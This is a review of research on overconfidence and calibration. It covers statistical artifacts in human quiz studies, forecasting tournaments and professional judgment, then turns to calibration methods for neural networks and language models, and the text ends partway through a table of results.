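Kahneman and Tversky (1996) argued in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that overconfidence has practical consequences. A patient whose surgeon is 99% confident of a full recovery, they wrote, may justifiably be upset to learn that such statements come true only 75% of the time. They added that, whether or not philosophers allow probabilities for single events, experimenters had told participants to match their confidence to their accuracy. Participants who failed to do so had either overestimated their accuracy or misused the scale, in their view.

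Kahneman and Tversky also explained why people can be sure of each answer while expecting a modest total score. They distinguished an inside view, in which a person thinks about the details of the case at hand, from an outside view, in which the person treats it as one of many similar cases and asks how those turned out. People tend to prefer the inside view. For example, students and professors underestimate how long their academic projects will take, even though they know they usually do so.

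### How random error can look like bias

In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that people whose underlying judgments are perfectly calibrated can appear both underconfident and overconfident if their reports contain random error. This could explain an apparent contradiction between two kinds of experiment. In experiments on how people revise their opinions, researchers usually grouped judgments by the objective probability and found underconfidence. In calibration experiments, they grouped answers by stated confidence and usually found overconfidence.

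The reason is regression to the mean. Suppose that, across many sets of questions, mean confidence is related to accuracy on average by

Confidence = 0.75 + 0.5 × (accuracy − 0.75)

| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | +0.125 |
| 65% | 70% | +0.05 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 85% | 80% | −0.05 |
| 95% | 85% | −0.10 |

Confidence moves only half as far from 75% as accuracy does, which is a hard–easy effect even though people have no general tendency to be too confident. If confidence and accuracy vary equally across the sets, the reverse also holds, and accuracy moves on average only half as far from 75% as confidence does. Sets on which people are 95% confident then have an average accuracy of 85%. From the same data, a researcher who selects the sets with 95% accuracy will report 10 points of underconfidence, and one who selects the sets with 95% confidence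 will report 10 points of overconfidence.

Brenner and colleagues accepted that the two ways of plotting the data give different pictures, but replied that the oldest measure of overconfidence, mean confidence minus overall accuracy, is the same whichever variable is on the horizontal axis. In the example it is zero if accuracy averages 75%. Among the students who estimated percentages for one of the personality profiles, the mean estimate was 72% and the true mean was 56%, which is 16 points of overconfidence by this measure.

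The reply supports the finding of average overconfidence in a given data set, but not the hard–easy effect, which appears when researchers group sets by accuracy. Brenner and colleagues conceded this, describing the effect as partly statistical. Harvey (1997), reviewing the field in *Confidence in Judgment*, likewise observed that proponents of the regression explanation seemed to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. But the reply depends on random errors cancelling out on average, which they don't do near the ends of a confidence scale.

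### Scale ends, shared error and regression

In their 2000 paper, Juslin, Winman and Olsson named three statistical problems, each of which could create a hard–easy effect by itself. One arises because the confidence scale stops at 50% and 100%. Suppose someone is guessing, and her reports are equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Half the time she says 60%, and the other half she says 50% because the scale doesn't go down to 40%. Her reports average 55%, so she looks overconfident by 5 points. On questions where she is rightly certain, she says 100% half the time and 90% the other half. Those reports average 95%, so she looks underconfident by 5 points.

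Juslin and colleagues called another problem linear dependency. Researchers use the proportion correct both to measure how hard a set is and to calculate the overconfidence score, so any luck in the proportion correct affects both. Suppose people are 75% confident on each of four sets and would get 75% right in the long run, but by chance get 80%, 70%, 80% and 70% right. Their overconfidence scores are −0.05, +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, which looks like a perfect hard–easy effect even though the sets are equally hard. Luck of this size is normal, because the standard error of the proportion correct on a test of 50 such questions is about 6 percentage points.

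Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later worked out exactly when the effect must appear. Let d be the proportion correct on a test and f the mean confidence. Across many tests,

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

A negative covariance is a hard–easy effect. The covariance is negative whenever the standard deviation of confidence, multiplied by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, is smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy. This is always true when confidence varies less than accuracy, as it did in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 experiments.

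Merkle found that even an ideal judge, whose stated confidence in each answer is exactly its chance of being right, will almost always show the hard–easy effect. She will look underconfident on tests where she is lucky and overconfident on tests where she is unlucky. If her true confidence is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, random error in her reports would need a standard deviation of about 0.4 to remove the effect. Estimates of this error from real data are between 0.12 and 0.17. The effect therefore cannot help researchers choose between theories of confidence, including Griffin and Tversky's.

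The last problem is regression, and Juslin and colleagues treated part of it as real. If people are overconfident about a hard topic every time researchers repeat the test, measurement error is not the cause. But Juslin and colleagues doubted that a biased search for reasons could be the cause either. For that to explain the whole pattern, people would have to look for supporting reasons on hard topics and for opposing reasons once they were getting more than 75% right.

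### A review of 130 samples

All these problems tend to raise the overconfidence score when accuracy is below about 75% and lower it when accuracy is higher. Juslin and colleagues therefore proposed that overconfidence should count as a bias in how people think only if it appears at all or most levels of accuracy. They found no study with randomly drawn general-knowledge questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident.

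This criterion could miss a real bias. If statistical effects lower the overconfidence score by 5 points on an easy set, people who are overconfident by 4 points will look underconfident by 1 point. Finding no overconfidence on easy sets is therefore evidence only against a large bias.

Juslin and colleagues also set narrow criteria for including a study. They took only two-choice questions on general knowledge, with confidence given from 50% to 100%, and left out results that an experimental treatment had significantly changed. They counted a sample as representative only if the researchers had explicitly defined a population and drawn from it at random. They counted everything else as selected, so some samples in that group may in fact have been representative, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller than it was. By June 1998 they had 95 selected samples and 35 representative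 ones, each from different participants. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Selected samples | Representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.02 |
| Proportion correct | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.02 |
| Overconfidence score | +0.09 ± 0.02 | +0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Average gap, ignoring its direction | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |

The 1991 theory and Juslin's version of it predict this pattern. People seem to have adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of each representative sample. They could also have got the near-zero score by always stating about the same confidence, like the forecaster who always says 70%, but then the typical gap in a single sample would probably have been larger than the 3 points found. The scores also stayed around zero whether people's mean confidence on a sample was high or low, which would be unlikely if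 they ignored difficulty.

Juslin and colleagues answered Griffin and Tversky by comparing representative and selected samples that were equally hard. They took the 12 representative samples on which people got less than 70% right and matched them with 29 selected samples that had the same proportions correct. Accuracy averaged 65% in both groups. The overconfidence score was +0.10 on the selected samples and +0.05 on the representative ones, each with an interval of ±0.02.

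Because accuracy was the same, the difference in overconfidence must come from confidence, which was about 75% on the selected samples and 70% on the representative ones. The theory can explain why confidence was lower on the representative samples. A random sample is hard when people's cues are weak, and people seem to notice this and lower their confidence. They have no way of noticing when a selected sample is hard because good cues happen to fail.

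The matched comparison supplies the evidence that Brenner and colleagues had said was missing. Random sampling was associated with less overconfidence even at equal difficulty. But the studies differed in many other ways, so Juslin and colleagues were cautious about the cause. Half of the overconfidence remained with random sampling. The 7 points of overconfidence that Griffin and Tversky found for state populations are close to the average for hard random samples, so their result was not a fluke.

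### What survived the corrections

Juslin and colleagues then asked how much of the hard–easy effect would remain without the statistical problems. They measured the effect as the slope of the overconfidence score against the proportion correct. A slope of −0.5, as in the regression example, means the score falls by 5 points for every 10-point rise in the proportion correct.

The corrections required raw data, so they could correct only the 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. To correct for the effect of the scale's ends, they fitted a model in which people judge accurately but report their judgments with random error. They estimated that this error had a standard deviation of about 0.14, enough to produce a slope of −0.22 by itself.

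To address linear dependency, they borrowed a method from Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask*. They split the questions in each sample into two parts, used one to measure accuracy and the other to measure overconfidence, and then swapped them. This prevents a lucky result in one part from affecting both measures at once.

| Data | Slope, with 95% interval |
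|---|---|
| All 95 selected samples | −0.72 ± 0.10 |
| All 35 representative samples | −0.53 ± 0.15 |
| 17 representative samples, uncorrected | −0.63 ± 0.31 |
| Same 17, corrected for scale ends | −0.41 ± 0.31 |
| Same 17, corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 ± 0.27 |
| Same 17, with both corrections | −0.20 ± 0.27 |

With both corrections, the predicted score was +0.03 on a set where people get half the answers right and −0.06 on a set where they get everything right. Juslin and colleagues concluded that the hard–easy effect had almost disappeared. That conclusion is too firm, because the interval for the effect runs from −0.47 to +0.07, which includes both no effect and a fairly strong one. The interval may also be too narrow, because each sample supplied two data points.

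The correction for scale ends also assumes that people's underlying judgments are accurate and attributes the misfit to random error. Merkle notes that the error term in this kind of model can include systematic biases, so the correction may have removed some real bias along with the noise. Juslin and colleagues themselves warned that mistakes could accumulate when they applied one correction after another.

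Klayman and colleagues used their methods in three new experiments and still found systematic gaps between confidence and accuracy, including an overall tendency to be overconfident. The gaps varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty. Some people were also consistently more overconfident than others. These results are hard for either side to explain, since one held that difficulty was the main cause of overconfidence and the other that fair sampling would remove it.

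The format of the question mattered most. People showed little overconfidence when choosing between two answers, but a great deal when giving a range that should contain the right answer with a stated probability, such as 90%. Juslin and colleagues accepted this difference and thought that random error explained most of it, though people also adjusted too little from their first guess. In a later review, *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished overestimating one's performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. They found that excessive certainty was the most persistent.

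This limits what we can learn about consequential work from two-choice quizzes. Someone planning a project has to estimate its cost or completion date and say how far off the estimate might be, which is much more like giving a range than choosing between two cities.

### Random samples from which population?

Random sampling also depends on the choice of population, as the varying cut-offs for German cities had shown. The choice is even harder for broader subjects, and Kahneman and Tversky asked what would count as a random set of questions about geography, politics or baseball.

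In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig describe an experiment that shows how much this choice matters. Austrian students judged which city had more inhabitants in each of 100 pairs of American cities. Ten students got random pairs from the 72 cities with more than 200,000 people, and ten others got random pairs from the 32 with more than 400,000.

| Population of cities | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score |
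|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 people | 70.7% | 72.3% | −0.016 |
| More than 400,000 people | 73.6% | 61.5% | +0.121 |

Both samples were random, and the narrower population consisted of the biggest cities in the wider one. The students knew more about these cities and so were more confident about them, but their knowledge helped them less in judging which of two cities was larger. When a student recognized only one city in a pair, that city was the larger one in 77.4% of such pairs from the wider population and 69.3% from the narrower one. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only ten students, but 40 other students who received specially arranged pairs showed a similar difference.

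Hoffrage added a condition to the 1991 theory. People will be well calibrated only if researchers draw questions at random from the population in which those people learned their cues. Hoffrage and Hertwig admitted that they didn't know how to identify that population. Any random sample is a biased sample of some wider or narrower class, and people may not have a definite class in mind.

The added condition also makes the theory harder to test. If people are overconfident on a random sample of questions, the theory's defenders can say that the researchers chose the wrong population. To rule this out, the researchers would have to specify the right population before seeing the results.

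Hoffrage and Hertwig suggested some practical ways around the problem. Researchers can use every member of a small class, such as all African states, build an artificial environment and control what people learn in it, or count how often people come across different cases in daily life. Brunswik had gone further in the 1940s by taking his questions from daily life. An experimenter accompanied a student around Berkeley, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. The same approach would work for professional judgment if an experimenter interrupted people at random during their work and later checked their judgments.

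### Reading a quiz score

An overconfidence score of +0.10 means little without the proportion correct. At 55% correct, random error and the limits of the confidence scale could account for much of the score, whereas at 85% it would be much stronger evidence of bias. A score near zero at 75% correct is also weak evidence of good calibration if it comes from a single set of questions, because the statistical effects change direction at about that accuracy. To show that one group or kind of question produces more overconfidence than another, researchers have to compare them at equal accuracy or use split samples.

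The test itself can change people's confidence. In *Option Fixation*, Sieck and colleagues (2007) cite an experiment in which people who first received feedback on a few especially hard questions were less overconfident on the rest. They suggest that the participants had learned to expect tricky questions. People who expect tricky questions may look well calibrated on a tricky test but be too cautious elsewhere.

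A clear gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. The philosopher Kevin Dorst gives an example in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020). An urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws one coin and tosses it 100 times. Before the draw, a rational person is 60% confident that each toss will land heads. But the tosses will land either all heads or all tails, so that person is certain to be badly miscalibrated. Dorst recommends working out how far a rational person would depart from perfect calibration on a given test, then comparing real people with that prediction.

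When a person's confidence doesn't match her accuracy, the cause affects what someone relying on her should do about it, even if they don't care whether her confidence is rational. If she looked overconfident because a quiz writer had chosen misleading questions, lowering her stated confidence on ordinary cases will make it less accurate. If the mismatch came from random error in her reports, averaging several of her judgments should help. If she puts too much trust in strong impressions based on little evidence, she will probably also be overconfident in her work when she has little evidence.

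## Human calibration in professional work and forecasting

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated professionals. A 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a probability of rain, the share of rainy days came close to the stated percentage. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) gives the average Brier score of these forecasts for the next day as 0.13. That score alone does not establish good calibration, because someone who says "20%" every day in a place where it rains one day in five already scores 0.16.

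Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found in 1981 that physicians greatly overestimated the probability that patients with a cough had pneumonia.

In 1987 Gideon Keren asked bridge players how likely a contract was to succeed, meaning that the side that won the bidding would take as many tricks as it had promised. Experts were well calibrated, but amateurs were overconfident, so later writers have correctly cited the study as evidence of both. Moore and colleagues list bridge players among people who show overconfidence, while Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, list professional players among the well calibrated.

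Psychologists often attribute good calibration to fast feedback on many similar cases. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and a bridge player learns within minutes whether the contract succeeded. But feedback isn't always enough, even in bridge. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their results before each session and learned the results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, yet their predictions were overconfident. Good calibration on single contracts may therefore not extend to a whole session, although no one has compared the two in the same players.

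The physicians' errors have two other possible explanations. Most people with a cough do not have pneumonia, so a doctor who considers how well the symptoms fit the disease but forgets how rare it is will overestimate its probability. Doctors may also overstate the probability because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, though this only justifies ordering X-rays when the probability is low. Comparing stated probabilities with final diagnoses can't distinguish between these explanations.

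### Grading inventions when most fail

A Canadian service for inventors provides a clearer test of the effect of base rates, or how often an outcome occurs across all cases of a given kind. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, followed up 559 product ideas that the service's analysts had reviewed between 1989 and 1993. An analyst rated each idea on 37 attributes, compared it with a few similar ideas from a large library of past reviews, and gave it an overall grade from A to E, which colleagues then discussed. Each review took five to seven hours. Only 60 of the ideas (11%) ever earned sales revenue.

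The analysts were experienced and careful, but they received poor feedback. An idea took about a year and a half to reach the market, and the service learned of successes mainly from newspaper clippings. Åstebro and Koehler predicted that the analysts would rank ideas well but overestimate their chances, because the procedure focused them on the details of each idea rather than on how rarely ideas succeed. They also followed up 465 ideas reviewed between 1994 and 2001.

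| Grade | Ideas, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may proceed, needs more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: may proceed, modest returns likely | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the earlier period the analysts ranked the ideas well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but 103 of the 148 ideas they graded C or better failed. Åstebro and Koehler counted those grades as predictions of success. The senior analyst had guessed that fewer than 10% of ideas would succeed commercially, which was about right for the whole group, yet the analysts gave encouraging grades to 26% of them.

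This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than stated probabilities would be. A grade of C meant the inventor should expect modest returns, and an analyst could reasonably give it to an idea with a 20% chance if they thought discouraging a good invention was worse than encouraging a bad one.

In the later sample, the analysts had become more cautious and gave 82% of ideas a D. The counts in the table imply an AUROC of only about 0.60, so the analysts' earlier skill at ranking ideas did not last, even within the same organization.

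The table can also be used to test recalibration. If the service had replaced each later grade with that grade's earlier success rate, it would have expected about 33 of the 465 ideas to reach the market, and 40 did. The average forecast would have been nearly right, but using the grades would have been no more accurate than giving every idea the earlier overall rate of 11%, which produces about the same Brier score, 0.08.

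### Training on quiz questions

If feedback at work improves calibration, feedback on quiz questions might too, and that improvement might carry over to other tasks. The main test is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's eleven-session training study, in which people learned quickly but the improvement carried over to only some other tasks. Koriat and colleagues report figures for the 12 trainees on questions about as hard as their own. The overconfidence score fell from +0.063 to +0.020, and the calibration error from 0.015 to 0.005.

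Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then ran a second experiment with only three sessions and found the same pattern. Koriat and colleagues inferred that people had not simply learned what "70%" means, because the gain did not carry over to some tasks that used the same confidence scale with different content. With 12 trainees, modest gains on other tasks are also hard to distinguish from no gain.

Training can also improve one aspect of confidence and harm another. In a later experiment, some people received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, which reduced their overconfidence but did not help them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Others received information about the subject they were judging, which helped them tell right answers from wrong ones but made them more overconfident.

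### A three-year forecasting tournament

Moore and colleagues analysed the largest test outside the laboratory, a forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, wrote questions about world events relevant to government policy, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. They could revise a forecast until the question closed, and they regularly saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard.

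On average the forecasters gave their preferred outcome a probability of 65.4%, and it occurred 63.3% of the time, for an overconfidence score of +0.021. In the quiz studies reviewed by Juslin and colleagues, people got almost the same share right (64%) on the selected quizzes, but their overconfidence averaged +0.09. The match in difficulty isn't exact, since some tournament questions had up to five possible answers. Still, difficulty alone can't explain why the quizzes produced four times as much overconfidence.

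One reason, according to the item-selection theory, is that nobody can pick future events for their surprising outcomes, because the outcomes aren't known yet. This also applied to the basketball predictions. IARPA did deliberately choose hard questions, though, and it avoided events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

The volunteers could also choose which questions to answer. The average forecaster attempted 65 of the 344 questions. Those who worked alone received the median score on any question they skipped, so they had a reason to answer only when they expected to beat it. Doctors and engineers usually can't decline the cases they find hardest to judge.

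Calibration was much worse at the top of the scale. Forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and these came true only 84% of the time, compared with 90% for forecasts made with 95% confidence. In the 500-question test described earlier, untrained people were right on 85% of the answers they called certain. The tournament forecasters claimed certainty about a third as often, but their claims were no more reliable. The worst results came from extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened.

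Moore and colleagues could test some causes directly because they had randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none.

| Condition | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | +0.043 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | +0.020 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | +0.028 |
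| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | +0.007 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, mostly by lowering their confidence, and the effect lasted through the forecasting year. This is the best evidence that calibration training can carry over to consequential questions. The hour of training included a calibration quiz, in which people stated their confidence in factual answers and then learned how accurate they had been. But the trainers also taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to use statistical models, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the quiz contributed anything.

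Even the untrained people working alone had less than half the overconfidence typical of selected quizzes. Feedback during the tournament doesn't seem to have produced this result, because calibration was good from the start and people with three years' experience did no better than newcomers. The questions also ranged from papal elections to North Korean nuclear tests, so the forecasters didn't see the same kind of case repeatedly. Feedback may still have kept their calibration from getting worse, and the prospect of a public score may have made them careful from the first day.

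Confidence also rose with accuracy as a question's closing date approached and more information arrived, though it stayed slightly higher than accuracy. This matters for long tasks, which require forecasters to revise early estimates as the work proceeds. However, world events usually become easier to predict as the deadline nears, while a project can become less predictable when someone discovers a problem late.

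Political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, which Moore and colleagues cite, did worse. They were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average and by more than 20 when making long-term forecasts in their own fields. They had no training in probability, no prompt feedback and no reward for accuracy. In the tournament, people who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably better calibrated on it.

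### Superforecasters on laboratory problems

Mellers and colleagues tested the other direction, asking whether "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of forecasters in each tournament year, also did better on laboratory tasks. In two surveys, completed by 173 and 67 superforecasters, they compared this group with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates.

One task consisted of problems about updating a probability. For example, 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. Given a positive result, the probability of cancer is

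0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Forty percent of superforecasters came within a percentage point of this answer, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Superforecasters did best on all five such problems. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as people in the other groups who got it wrong.

In another task, participants said what number a phrase such as "likely" implied in a sentence about a future event. Superforecasters gave narrower ranges for most phrases and put more distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Overall, they were best or tied for best on every kind of task. The correlation between being a superforecaster and a composite of the survey's measures was 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other.

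These results suggest that people who forecast well also tend to reason well about probability. They provide little evidence about calibration, because no task compared people's confidence in their answers with their accuracy. The cause is also unclear. Superforecasters worked in elite teams, while the regular forecasters in the comparison worked alone and had no training in probability. Superforecasters also scored higher on intelligence tests, and greater intelligence may have helped them both forecast and solve the problems.

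### Three kinds of overconfidence

A person can be overconfident in one sense and underconfident in another. Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimation of one's own performance, overplacement of oneself relative to other people, and overprecision, or excessive certainty. The tournament forecasters slightly overestimated how often they would be right. But they underplaced themselves when they placed their expertise on each question in one of five equal groups, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Their average was 2.44, although the average for everyone should be 3.

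Most quiz studies can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is 95% sure that absinthe is a liqueur, but is right on only 80% of answers like this, has overestimated how well she is doing on the quiz (overestimation) and is too sure of her belief about absinthe (overprecision). With a single two-choice question, these are the same error and produce the same number.

Asking people about their score on a whole quiz separates over- or underestimating the score from being too precise about it. A person can predict that she will get 5 out of 10 right and also say how likely each score from 0 to 10 is. If she gets 8, she has underestimated her score. If she was also 95% sure that it would be between 4 and 6, she was probably too precise.

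Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes each. After the hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores, guessing an average of 1.50 right when the true average was 0.71, but they also exaggerated how much worse they had done than others. After the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores, guessing 8.64 when the true average was 8.86, and exaggerated how much better they had done than others.

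The explanation is another case of regression. After a quiz, a person combines what she expected with her impression of how it went:

Estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose she expected 5, correctly senses that she got 1, and uses a weight of 0.2. She estimates 1.8, which is too high. She knows less about how others did, so for them she uses a weight of 0.5 and estimates 3. She overestimates her own score but still concludes she did worse than average.

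This model doesn't predict overprecision, which appeared on quizzes of every difficulty. To measure it, Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which each student gave about 90% probability. These ranges contained the true score 73% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time before students saw the quiz and 86% once they had taken it. Overprecision was therefore greatest when students were predicting their performance on work they had not yet begun.

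### Ranges and expertise

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that people's 90% ranges usually contain the true value between 30% and 60% of the time. Professionals did little better in studies the paper cites, where managers in advertising, oil and finance gave 90% or 95% ranges in their own fields that contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. One manufacturer built a factory too small to meet demand because its marketing staff had given too narrow a range for future sales.

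To study the effects of expertise, McKenzie and colleagues gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the technology industry. Each group served as experts on one subject and novices on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not easily explain the results.

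On questions about percentages, experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference that was not significant. Yet the experts knew more. The middle of their ranges was closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower. A range contains the true value only if

|true value − midpoint| ≤ width / 2

If expertise halves both the error of an estimate and the width of its range, the range contains the true value just as often as before. On questions about quantities, such as the number of students enrolled, experts' ranges did contain the true value slightly more often (43% against 36%), because their estimates were more accurate and their ranges were no narrower.

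The narrower ranges are useful because an estimate that is usually close helps a planner even if its stated confidence is wrong. But clients may expect the ranges to contain the true value more often than they do. When McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict the results for percentages, the students expected experts' ranges to succeed about 75% of the time and novices' about 48%. They were roughly right about the novices but greatly overestimated the experts.

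### Whether overconfidence is a personal trait

If some people are consistently more overconfident than others, a quiz could show whose confidence at work needs adjusting. In 2023, Lawson, Larrick and Soll reported strong evidence for such stable differences, but results from later experiments were more mixed. In one, 381 baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement, but 0.68 for overprecision.

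The correlations are low partly because the tests were short. The fans' scores on the baseball predictions had a standard deviation of 1.55, close to the 1.58 expected from tossing a coin for each game, so the differences in accuracy were mostly luck. Because overconfidence is calculated by subtracting accuracy from confidence, that luck obscures any consistency in a person's overconfidence. When 138 of the fans repeated the experiment ten months later, each measure of overconfidence correlated with its earlier value, but the correlations were only between 0.17 and 0.46.

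The high correlation for overprecision also doesn't show that the same people are consistently miscalibrated. The experimenters asked each fan how other participants' scores would be spread out, then subtracted the spread of that answer from the true spread. The true spread was the same for everyone on a given task, so the measure ranks people only by how narrow their answers were. The correlation therefore shows that some people consistently give narrower answers than others, and the average answer was in fact too wide on all three tasks.

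Overconfidence on quizzes seems only weakly linked to overconfidence on more practical tasks. One study found a correlation of 0.3 between overestimation on a general-knowledge test and on a test of eyewitness memory. Another compared general knowledge with sliding pennies into a target and found correlations between 0.07 and 0.24. A correlation of 0.3 means that overestimation on one test accounts for only 9% of the variation in overestimation on the other.

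A person's quiz score is therefore a poor basis for correcting their confidence at work. The tournament shows that people can be well calibrated, on average, about consequential events, and that a short course can help. But those forecasters were judging events they did not control, with a fixed list of outcomes and a clear date by which the answer would be known. There is less evidence on people's own extended work, and it is less encouraging. Bridge players were too optimistic about their sessions, and students and professors were too optimistic about when they would finish their projects.

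## Language models on quiz questions, 2017–2024

Overconfidence in computer models at first looked much easier to correct than overconfidence in people. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested classifiers, which assign an image or a text to one of a fixed set of categories. A 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on tasks with two categories, but Guo and colleagues found that newer, more accurate networks were overconfident. On images in 100 categories, a 5-layer network of an old design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049, compared with 0.165 for a 110-layer network.

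A network's training score improves when it puts more probability on the right category. Once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve that score only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

The most effective correction, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number. A classifier calculates a score zₖ for each category k and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

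pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence. With two categories and T = 2, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, so 99% confidence becomes 91%. The top category stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues chose T using examples with known answers, and the ECE of the 110-layer network fell from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers instead raised the ECE to 0.255, because it fitted the quirks of those examples.

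Temperature scaling is a form of recalibration. Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to choose the temperature T came from the same distribution as the test examples, so their result doesn't show that the same T will work on different data. They also found that larger networks were worse calibrated, but early tests of language models suggested the opposite.

### Five ways to read a model's confidence

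A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers have to decide how to turn these probabilities into a measure of the model's confidence in an answer.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of a letter such as "B", or multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer | Depends on the wording as well as the content |
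| P(True) | Show the model its own answer and read the probability it gives to "True" | The model's own mistakes tend to look plausible to it |
| P(IK), for "I know" | Train an extra output to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly | Needs many graded answers for training |
| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model to write down a probability | May imitate how people talk about confidence |
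| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and count how many answers match | Costs more, and a model can repeat the same mistake |

The wording problem makes token probabilities hard to use for free text. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them. Long answers can be worded in so many ways that each wording gets almost no probability. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. It got 52.3% of them right, and the probability of the whole text had an ECE of 0.523, so the probabilities must have been close to zero for nearly every solution, right or wrong.

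### Lettered options and self-evaluation

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic avoided the wording problem by giving models lettered options and reading the probability of each letter. They tested four pretrained models, which had learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

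The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including logic problems that were difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse when models had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can pick the best of several options by comparing them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is right, and open-ended work requires the same kind of judgment.

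Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short programming tasks and passages with the last word missing. Without solved examples, P(True), the probability a model gave that its answer was right, was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

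The examples mainly improved calibration rather than discrimination. Since they came from the same test, they may have shown the model how often answers to such questions are right. Someone using a model on an unusual project would have no comparable examples to give it. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question also helped, but less for programs and worked solutions than for short answers.

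### Predicting success on new kinds of question

P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, provided the strongest early evidence that models might have a general ability to predict whether they will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues generated 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained a model to predict the share that were right. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The researchers then tested the 52-billion-parameter version on other tasks, and trained another version on every task except school mathematics.

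| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
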